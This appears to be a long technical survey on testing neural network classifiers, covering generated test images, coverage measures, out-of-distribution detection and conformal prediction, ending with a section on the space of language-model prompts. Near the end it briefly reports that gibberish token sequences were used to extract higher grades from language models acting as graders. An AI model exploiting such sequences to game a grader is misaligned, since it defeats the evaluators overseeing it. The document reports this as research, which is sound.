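A VAE trained only on handwritten digits makes good copies of new digits but usually a poor copy of a shoe. The reconstruction error is the difference between an image and its copy, for example the average squared difference between their pixel values. SelfOracle and DAIV, the two automatic checks in Riccio and Tonella's study, reject an image when the VAE copies it too poorly. Similar scores can flag strange inputs while a system is in use.

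The two checks set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images, and the tester chooses a false alarm rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the value that 1 per cent of the fitted distribution lies above. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent, which should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. The procedure uses no invalid images, so the chosen rate doesn't indicate how many of them will pass.

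DAIV computes its score from the mean and spread that its decoder gives for each pixel. It also needs a dataset from outside the task to set a threshold on that score. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates ordinary images from the outside ones, so the result depends on which outside dataset is used. Riccio and Tonella used pictures of clothes as the outside set for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photos for house numbers, and celebrity portraits for ImageNet. The portraits worked badly because the VAE for ImageNet could rebuild many of them about as well as ImageNet photos.

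### How people judged the generated images

Each generator in the study started from images of 5s and produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images, starting from pizzas. In the table, the share of images that the 220 crowd workers judged valid leaves out images on which they disagreed. The last column gives the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

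| Task | Generator | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Judged valid by people | Kept its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
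| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

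The 85 per cent for SelfOracle on DLFuzz's digits conflicts with the study's detailed counts, in which SelfOracle accepted all 99 digits that the workers agreed on.

Averaged over the three tasks, the automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the images and matched people's verdicts 78 per cent of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a check that accepted every image would have matched people more often than either DAIV or SelfOracle did. Across all the generators, pairs of workers agreed on 914 images and rejected only 95 of them, so such a check would have matched their verdicts about 90 per cent of the time.

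SelfOracle rejected 29 invalid images, but only by rejecting nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, valid or not. It accepted every invalid image from the other generators. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 invalid images, but also 216 valid ones. Many of those valid images were digits on a slightly grey background. People could read them easily, but every background in the training set was pure black.

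To be a useful test, a valid image must also keep its original label. People judged 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9 per cent of those still showed a 5. Most had become other digits, which the classifier may well have read correctly. People confirmed roughly six of Sinvad's 100 supposed errors on house numbers. Neither automatic check can detect the changed digits, because a 5 that has become a perfect 1 looks just like the training data.

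Small pixel changes were the safest overall. At least 96 per cent of DLFuzz's images were valid on every task, although half of its house numbers did not keep their original label. Many of those photos are small and blurred, so people may have misread some of the originals too. A smaller share of DeepXplore's images were valid, partly because its lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black.

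### Newer generative models

Researchers have since tried stronger generative models. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds within one search method. Besides VAEs, they used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text description.

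The search kept 25 latent codes at a time. It scored each one by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, then combined and mutated the codes with the lowest scores. It stopped when a score became negative, which meant that the classifier's answer had changed. As before, two people assessed each image, and 364 people took part in total. The table shows how many images per 100 seeds both people judged valid and still fitting the original label. The first number is for small mutations and the second is for mutations that started ten times as large.

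| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

The diffusion model was clearly best for complex photos. But with large mutations, it changed the classifier's answer for 87 CIFAR-10 seeds, and people confirmed only 37 of those cases as errors. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model design, because the diffusion model was a version of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge collection of web images, while the VAEs and GANs were trained only on the classifier's training data.

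One way to get more valid images from a GAN is to keep its latent codes closer to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this method, known as truncation. It replaces a latent code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average code and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ at 0.6, a value that was 2 above average moves to 1.2 above average.

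For each truncation setting, Merabishvili and colleagues generated 25 handwritten digits that changed a classifier's answer. Two assessors decided whether each was still a valid example of its original class. Without truncation, 11 of the 25 were judged valid. Truncation with ψ at 0.6 raised this to 20, but at 0.5 it fell to 17. On CIFAR-10, the best setting raised the number from 13 to 17.

With so few images, the true rates for digits could plausibly be from about 24 to 65 per cent without truncation and from 59 to 93 per cent with it. The 80 per cent is also the best result from several settings, which tends to inflate it. Truncation also makes images more typical, so the digits that passed at 0.6 differed less from one another than those that passed without truncation. This is a disadvantage for a tester looking for unusual inputs.

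### Counting active neurons

A tester who can generate unlimited images needs some way to decide when to stop. For ordinary software, testers often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run, since a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. One image runs nearly all the code of a neural network, so the developers of DeepXplore proposed counting neurons, the network's individual units, instead. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t,

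neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

How many units a test input covers depends heavily on the network's design. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two networks that perform equally well but use different units. Sigmoid units always give an output above zero, so with a threshold of zero a single image covers nearly all of them. Tanh units can give negative outputs, so the same image covers far fewer.

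More detailed versions divide each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range that occurred in training, so a test set can score higher by including images unlike any the system should handle. According to Riccio and Tonella, an earlier study by Dola and colleagues found that pixel-based generators produce many invalid images and that these raise coverage scores.

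Early experiments found higher coverage in test sets with more attacks, but the sets differed in size, so the extra inputs alone could explain the rise. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with a CIFAR-10 network. A set of 5,000 photos covered 58.5 per cent of the neurons' sections. Adding 5,000 attacked images raised this to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 ordinary photos instead raised it slightly more, to 64.5 per cent.

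Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size for nine combinations of dataset and network. Measures that count neurons generally had at most a weak positive relationship with the share of inputs that revealed errors. Surprise coverage did better. It measures how far the network's internal response to each input differs from its responses to training data, and how much of the range of these differences the tests cover. One version had at least a moderate relationship with errors in more than half of the combinations.

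Deliberately raising neuron coverage doesn't help much either. Harel-Canada (2019), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two standard attacks so that they also activated more neurons, and generated 1,623 test sets. Of 48 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, only 2 were strongly positive and half were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. In one example, the images in a test set with 33.0 per cent coverage were visibly noisier than those in a set with 28.9 per cent coverage of the same network.

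Neuron coverage does help with some tasks, though. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of choosing which 50 to 200 inputs to label from a larger pool. For three networks that read handwritten digits, choosing by neuron coverage found an average of 2 to 13 errors, compared with 1 to 7 for random choice and 51 to 69 for choosing the inputs on which the network was least certain. For networks that classify film reviews, neuron coverage did much worse than random choice. But in seven of eight settings for predicting a car's steering angle, it did better than random choice, in one case finding 72 errors instead of 42.

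A test set chosen to contain many errors can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. For one digit-classification network in the same study, accuracy on the least certain inputs differed from accuracy on the whole pool by 52 percentage points, while accuracy on a random selection differed by less than 1 point. The same caution applies to generated images, because the rule of three requires inputs drawn from the conditions of use.

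Coverage might also guide a generator towards images that make a network more robust after retraining. Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on images they had generated using seven coverage measures. Accuracy on further generated images rose by an average of 78 points, with only modest differences between the measures. Generating images took about two hours with the fastest measure, but more than two days with one that counts sections of each neuron's range. Every run used some measure of coverage, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them works better than unguided changes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between neuron-based coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

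### Coverage in a learned latent space

A tester can measure how much of the input variation the tests cover, rather than counting neurons. Byun and colleagues call their version Manifold Combination Coverage. A VAE encodes each test image as d latent numbers, and the tester divides the range of each number into k bins that hold equal shares of the training images. This gives kᵈ cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test image.

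Byun and colleagues illustrated this with two latent numbers, each divided into ten bins, which gave 100 cells. They encoded 45 handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out 2s and 6s, and the encoded digits filled 34 cells. When they decoded empty cells into images, some were 2s and 6s. A tester can therefore see what is missing, which they could not learn from an inactive neuron.

They also used the measure to build test sets, adding an input only if it filled a new cell. For predicting steering angles, 31 to 65 per cent of the inputs in these sets caused failures, compared with about 17 per cent of randomly chosen inputs. For digits and CIFAR-10 photos, the method was no better than random choice. The steering results may differ because the driving images in the test pool came from different circumstances than the training images.

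The number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. The smaller of the two settings that Byun and colleagues used for these tests has seven latent numbers with five bins each. That makes 78,125 cells, so 10,000 test images can fill at most 13 per cent of them. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, report around 10⁸¹ combinations for several of their datasets. They therefore cover every combination of a few features rather than of all features, a method borrowed from ordinary software testing.

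Suppose a VAE uses 8 latent numbers, each divided into 5 bins. There are 5⁸, or 390,625, full combinations of bins. A tester could instead cover every combination of bins for each pair of latent numbers. There are 28 pairs with 5 × 5 combinations each, or 700 combinations in total. Each image covers 28 of them, one for each pair, so the tester needs at least 25 images. But if a classifier fails only on objects that are small, tilted and near the edge, a test set that covers every pair may still miss the failure. Covering every combination for each group of three latent numbers would mean covering 7,000 combinations.

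Before counting anything, Dola and colleagues also discard images that differ too much from the training data, so meaningless images can't raise the score. They ignore latent numbers that carry no information. In a dataset of simple shapes, for example, a VAE used five latent numbers for horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, while a sixth had no visible effect.

The last change excludes combinations that hardly ever occur. If the latent numbers follow independent standard normal distributions, the sum of their squares is usually close to the number of dimensions. With 8 numbers, the sum lies between about 2.2 and 17.5 for 95 per cent of images. A code with all eight values at 1.6 has a sum of 20.5, which is outside those limits, although 1.6 is not unusual for a single value. Leaving such combinations out of the total makes a score of 100 per cent possible. For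 a critical system, the tester can widen the limits, but this requires more tests.

CIT4DNN, a 2024 tool from the same research group, uses combinations in the latent space to generate images rather than to grade an existing set. It chooses the combinations, then decodes them into images meant to be both varied and rare.

### What the collection left out

A generative model learns from its training images which features vary. Suppose all the dog photos in a collection were taken in daylight. A VAE trained on them may learn latent numbers for pose, size and coat colour, but nothing in its training would lead it to learn one for darkness. A tester could cover all 700 pairs of bins without producing a night photo. If the tester added a real night photo, the filter might discard it because it is unlike the training data.

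The demonstration with missing 2s and 6s worked because the digits were missing only from the test set, and the VAE's training data contained them. If the training data had contained no 6s, no empty cell would have decoded into one.

A generator can still combine familiar features in new ways, such as a rare pose with a rare coat colour, and a classifier may fail on the combination. Features that the collection lacks have to come from another source. An engineer who sees that the operational domain includes fog can add artificial fog to clear photos, although it may not look realistic enough. A generator trained on far more images, such as Stable Diffusion, can draw a dog at night on request. But someone has to think of the request, and engineers tend to list hazards such as a sofa in the fast lane only after a car has encountered one.

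## Recognising and rejecting inputs outside the task

If a classifier of animal photos could recognise that a picture of a car is outside its task and decline to label it, nobody would have to test its answers on cars. The same would apply to images of static, which make up most of the input space.

Researchers call recognising and rejecting inputs outside the task out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input x a score s(x), and the system answers only if the score reaches a threshold. In this section, an ordinary input is one from the same source as the training data, and a foreign input is one that fits none of the classifier's labels. A false alarm is an ordinary input that the detector rejects, and a miss is a foreign input that it accepts.

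### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence in its own answer:

s(x) = the largest of p_1, …, p_K

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network's confidence in its prediction is still competitive with far more elaborate scores for detecting inputs outside the task. The obvious weakness of this score is that ReLU networks tend towards full confidence far from their training data.

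Softmax also uses only the gaps between the class scores f_k and discards their size. The energy score keeps the size:

s(x) = T log(e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T))

When the constant T is 1, the energy score is close to the largest class score. Suppose one image gets class scores of 10, 5 and 5, and another gets 3, −2 and −2. Both have a top probability of 98.7 per cent, but their energy scores are 10.01 and 3.01, so a threshold of 5 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

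Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Pixel distance works badly for photos, so they use the network's features, the values e(x) in the layer just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features μ_c of each class:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A difference of 2 adds 4 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but 400 if it is 0.1.

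The fourth score is the likelihood, log p(x), from a generative model of the training images. It needs no class labels, and it seems to measure what a detector should, which is how probable the input is under the data distribution.

### When foreign images look more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested likelihood with Glow, a model that can compute its density at any image exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of photos of animals and vehicles, and measured bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.464, while photos of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number is about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photo.

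Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake, as did Glow when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on pictures of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse mistake of giving CIFAR-10 photos the higher likelihood.

Part of the explanation is that a region of high density can contain very little probability if its volume is small. Take a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The density at its centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample, yet practically every sample lies about 55 away from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance. An input can therefore have a very high density and still look nothing like the data. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result partly to the fact that house-number photos vary less than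 CIFAR-10 photos, which puts them nearer the region of high density.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | ordinary)

and a model of ordinary inputs supplies only the bottom half. In their example, ordinary inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones come from the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. Given one random number of each kind, it picks out the foreign one 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats larger numbers as more suspicious and succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

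In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that methods using a ratio of likelihoods are principled, not just a fix. Such a method needs a second model of foreign inputs, so its success depends on how well that model matches the ones that actually arrive.

### Results on near and far images

Researchers usually report two figures, the AUROC and the FPR95. The AUROC is the chance that a random ordinary input gets a higher score than a random foreign one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The FPR95 is normally the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of ordinary ones. This is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and a detector that ignored its input would get 95 per cent. Some papers, such as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), instead fix the detection rate at 95 per cent and report the false alarm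 rate under the same name.

*OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of benchmarks, divides foreign images into near and far. Near images differ from the training data only in their classes, while far images also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 network, photos from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset are near and handwritten digits are far. The successor to *OpenOOD*, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), supports 40 detection methods. For ImageNet, *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports AUROCs of 51 to 81 per cent on near images and 54 to 97 per cent on far ones.

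In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an ImageNet classifier with 91.5 per cent accuracy. The table gives the best detector's result for each set of foreign images, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The first five sets are grouped as in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026).

| Foreign images | Group | Share accepted by the best detector |
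|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the best detector varied from set to set, and nobody can know in advance which one will work best on new foreign images. They also make the detectors look worse than they are in some cases, because several of the older sets contain images that do show ImageNet classes, which a detector should accept. On cleaned samples from 11 older sets, the best detector accepted 12.2 per cent of the images.

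Fi-ImageNet-1k is so hard because its images come from ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues took 2,597 test images that a recent relabelling project could not place in any of the 1,000 classes, and confirmed that 655 show something outside those classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish that the original dataset labels "electric ray". People had mistaken all of these images for a listed class. The training photos, which came from the same collection process, probably contain similar mistakes, so networks may have learned to accept some of these objects as members of listed classes.

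The same study tested models that match images with text, which can compare an image with the names of foreign classes as well as those on the list. The best model could tell the images apart only when given the correct foreign names. It accepted 51.3 per cent of the images when given about 20,000 foreign names from a language model, but only 6.0 per cent when given the correct names of the 522 foreign classes.

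A more accurate classifier does not always make inputs outside the task easier to detect. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection tended to improve with network accuracy up to 76.2 per cent, the accuracy of the standard version, and got slightly worse beyond that. No detector was best for every network.

Detectors can do much worse outside the usual photo benchmarks. In the almond-sorting task in *ICONIC-444*, when one of the two kinds of error was held at 5 per cent, the detector with the best average had an error rate of the other kind of 79.4 per cent for blanched peanuts and 93.4 per cent for rye flakes. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, five detectors had FPR95s between 92.8 and 94.7 per cent, hardly better than a detector that ignores its input.

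### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives a million ordinary inputs and 100 foreign ones. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the foreign inputs and raises false alarms on only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, which is far better than most results above. It then raises 95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so the share of real alarms is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94 per cent

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. At the benchmarks' usual false alarm rate of 5 per cent, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real, even if the detector caught all 100 foreign inputs.

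For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 32,000 ordinary inputs with no false alarms to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. A high AUROC does not establish a rate this low, because it averages over all thresholds and can hide poor performance at the strict ones.

Whether 10,000 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. A car that brakes every time would make 10,000 needless stops. But for a biologist searching a million wildlife camera pictures, the alarms reduce the number to check to 10,095, which still include 95 of the 100 foreign ones.

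### Three targets that detectors confuse

An input can be unlike the training data, outside the task, or likely to get a wrong answer. For example, a classifier might be trained on daylight photos of animals, with "dog" and "wolf" among its labels but not "fox".

| Input | Unlike the training data? | Outside the task? | Likely to get a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at night, still easy to recognise | Yes | No | No |
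| Fox in daylight | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Half-hidden dog that resembles a wolf | No | No | Yes |

A system should classify the dog at night and reject the fox. Perhaps it should also reject the half-hidden dog if a wrong label would do harm. We can't expect a single score to follow all three columns. Long et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some detectors also reject images whose style has changed greatly, even though this kind of covariate shift doesn't change the correct label.

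Li and colleagues argue that this confusion has no simple fix. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so its confidence and features may contain nothing that distinguishes an input from outside those classes. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7 per cent.

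A network's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input belongs to its task. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, so a network is reasonably unsure which label to give. Confidence-based scores separated these photos from images outside the task with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. Networks also labelled pictures of striped textures about as confidently as they labelled ordinary photos.

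To find out how much a better distance could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a set of near images. They call this error irreducible, though it is a limit for linear classifiers and a more flexible one might do better. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to features that didn't help. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others.

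The usual remedies also need advance knowledge of the foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to label images as keyboards, porcupines or "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third label. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Another remedy trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of foreign images. This improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images that belonged to the old classes but looked different.

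Averaging several networks to measure uncertainty about the parameters does not solve the problem either. That uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though foreign inputs are still outside the task.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) offers a partial reply by examining whether detectors look worse than they are because they were fitted on data that already include some of the foreign inputs. The paper's check for this mistake was correct on 23 of 24 standard pairings of ordinary and foreign data, and found no contamination in any of the far pairings. Contaminated fitting data therefore don't explain the failures on standard benchmarks, and the argument of Li and colleagues still stands.

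Detectors can still be useful despite that argument, because a score that measures the wrong thing can correlate with the right one, as it evidently does for the plants in iNaturalist. But good results on plants don't show that a detector will work on barbs, and the experiment with class names suggests that failures often come from missing knowledge of the foreign classes rather than missing information in the features.

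### What ordinary examples can teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any training method could learn to detect foreign inputs from ordinary examples alone. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with its own ordinary and foreign inputs. They call detection learnable if a single method approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of ordinary examples grows.

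They proved that this is impossible if the collection contains every situation, because ordinary and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose both sources produce a certain blurred picture with the same probability, and foreign inputs make up a share α of all inputs. Accepting the picture is then wrong with probability α, and rejecting it is wrong with probability 1 − α. Rejecting is better only if α is above one half, and ordinary examples contain no information about α.

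Even when ordinary and foreign inputs do not overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard neural networks, it is learnable in every situation without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but with one ordinary class, the network must be able to represent practically every way of dividing the inputs into ordinary and foreign. For 32 by 32 colour images, its parameters would need at least 10⁷³⁹⁸ bits.

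Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, the most intuitive of which is a gap between ordinary and foreign inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies the case where every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. A detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the examples fill in the region where ordinary inputs lie. If that region has a limited size, as it must for images, then for any required accuracy some fixed number of examples is enough.

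The number of examples needed may be impractical, though. If ordinary images lie on a 20-dimensional surface, halving the gap can multiply that number by 2²⁰, or about a million.

Garov and Chaudhuri found that, without a gap, detection can remain impossible even under a more lenient definition, which lets the number of examples depend on the situation. This disproved a conjecture by Fang's team. Detection becomes possible again if the probability density of either the ordinary or the foreign inputs changes smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

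The theory broadly matches the benchmarks, since far images resemble the case with a gap and near ones may involve overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the AUROC and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### The detector's own errors

A detector is also a function on the same vast input space, usually a learned one, so its outputs on untested inputs are as uncertain as the classifier's. Even if it rejects every one of thousands of random images, it may still accept a vast number of others. Adding a detector therefore means testing whether it accepts the right inputs instead of testing the classifier everywhere.

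Photos altered by an attack are especially hard to detect because they differ only slightly from ordinary ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 photos altered by the fast gradient sign method. The altered photos got scores closer to those of ordinary photos than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did, even though the attack targeted only the classifier.

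An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that gets both a wrong label and a high score from the detector. Detectors that do well against fixed collections of attacks often do much worse against this kind of search, as the embedding check in GeoDetect did. A credible test of a detector must therefore include attacks designed to fool it.

### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

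Two statistical methods guarantee an error rate without assuming anything about how the network works. One of them, selective classification, lets the system answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a tester fixes a threshold and tries the system on 10,000 new labelled photos. It answers 8,000 and gets 40 of them wrong, so its coverage is 80 per cent and its measured risk is 0.5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, its true risk is at most about 0.65 per cent. If the tester tries 100 thresholds and keeps the best, they need to calculate each bound at 99.95 per cent confidence for the final claim to hold at 95 per cent.

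Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The standard version works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each example, compute r = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right label.
3. For a permitted error rate of a, sort the n values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Call it q.
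4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and an error rate of 5 per cent, q is the 950th smallest value. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its r is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right label. The system can abstain whenever the set is empty or contains more than one label.

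The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the set could contain the right label for 99 per cent of dogs but only 60 per cent of a rare species. It also does not ensure that 95 per cent of the single-label answers are right, because the errors may be concentrated among them.

The same ranking argument can limit a detector's false alarms. If the detector rejects a new input only when its score is among the lowest 1 per cent of the combined list, the false alarm rate is at most 1 per cent, whichever score it uses. The argument does not limit how many inputs from outside the task the detector wrongly accepts, because the calculation includes no such inputs.

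Both methods assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples. Conformal prediction requires only that the examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A foreign input breaks this assumption, and no set of listed labels can contain its right answer. Fang and colleagues note that the theory of classifiers that may abstain also deals mainly with errors on ordinary inputs.

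The harm from answering foreign inputs depends on how common they are. If they make up a share π of all inputs and the system answers a share β of them, they add πβ to its rate of wrong answers. With 100 foreign inputs among a million ordinary ones, answering all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points. But an attacker who has found foreign images that the system accepts can send only those images, which makes both π and β equal to 1.

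## Language models and the space of possible prompts

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. At about 1,480 tokens, there are as many prompts as there are small colour images.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, just as nearly all possible images are static. If readable text allows an average of ten sensible choices for each next token, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ readable prompts of 1,000 tokens, or one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the total. Testers can't test all the readable ones either. A system that answered a billion prompts a day would process fewer than 10¹⁵ in 1,000 years.

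### What carries over from images

Distance between prompts is hard to define. An attacker can change a pixel by one level in 256, which nobody will see, but the smallest change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Adding "don't" to "delete the old files" reverses the request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed, and prompts have no obvious equivalent of an image's margin. Models turn each token into a list of numbers, and we can measure the distance between these lists, but almost all the points between them correspond to no text.

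Language models also have no fixed set of classes for whole outputs. At each step, a language model works like a classifier with one class per token, but most prompts allow many good continuations, and whether an answer is good depends on all of its tokens together. Someone has to judge the whole output before calling it an error.

Almost any readable request is within a chatbot's task. An animal classifier can reject a photo of a car, but people ask chatbots for poems, tax advice and computer code. A filter for out-of-scope inputs could at best remove gibberish, and even that would sometimes be a mistake, because a user may paste in a garbled file and ask what went wrong with it.

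The explanation for why image networks grow confident far from their data doesn't apply directly to text, because it depends on moving an input outwards along an endless ray, and there are only finitely many prompts of limited length. Many language models also rescale their internal values to a standard size before computing the scores, so the scores cannot grow without limit.

Language models can also have failures that are too rare for random tests to find but easy to find by deliberate search. Partly for this reason, Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, the task of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Stanislav Fort, one of them, sees vision as a small version of that task. People can recognise a cat but can't write down how they do it, so they teach the skill to a machine through examples, and they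 would have to teach it their values in much the same way. In vision, the machine agrees with people on almost every ordinary photo, yet anyone who searches for disagreements can find them. Vision also has fixed labels and public leaderboards, so researchers can measure progress. If they can't solve the problem in vision after more than ten years, they have little reason to expect it to be easier with values.

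The comparison with image classifiers is more useful as a warning about language models than as a plan for defending them. Defences against small changes to images have mostly failed even against larger changes to images, and text has no agreed measure of a small change. A language model could also remain easy to confuse without ever doing anything dangerous.

### How models respond to gibberish

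Salvatore and colleagues measured perceptual manifolds only for images and left language as an open question. They expect that, for any token, exponentially many gibberish sequences would make a model predict that token next with high probability. They point to Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), who used such sequences to get better grades from language models that grade answers.

Part of this expectation follows from counting. For each of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, one of the 100,000 tokens gets the highest score, so each token gets the highest score for an average of 10⁴⁹⁹⁵ prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. The count doesn't show how confident the model is in those predictions, so that would have to be measured.

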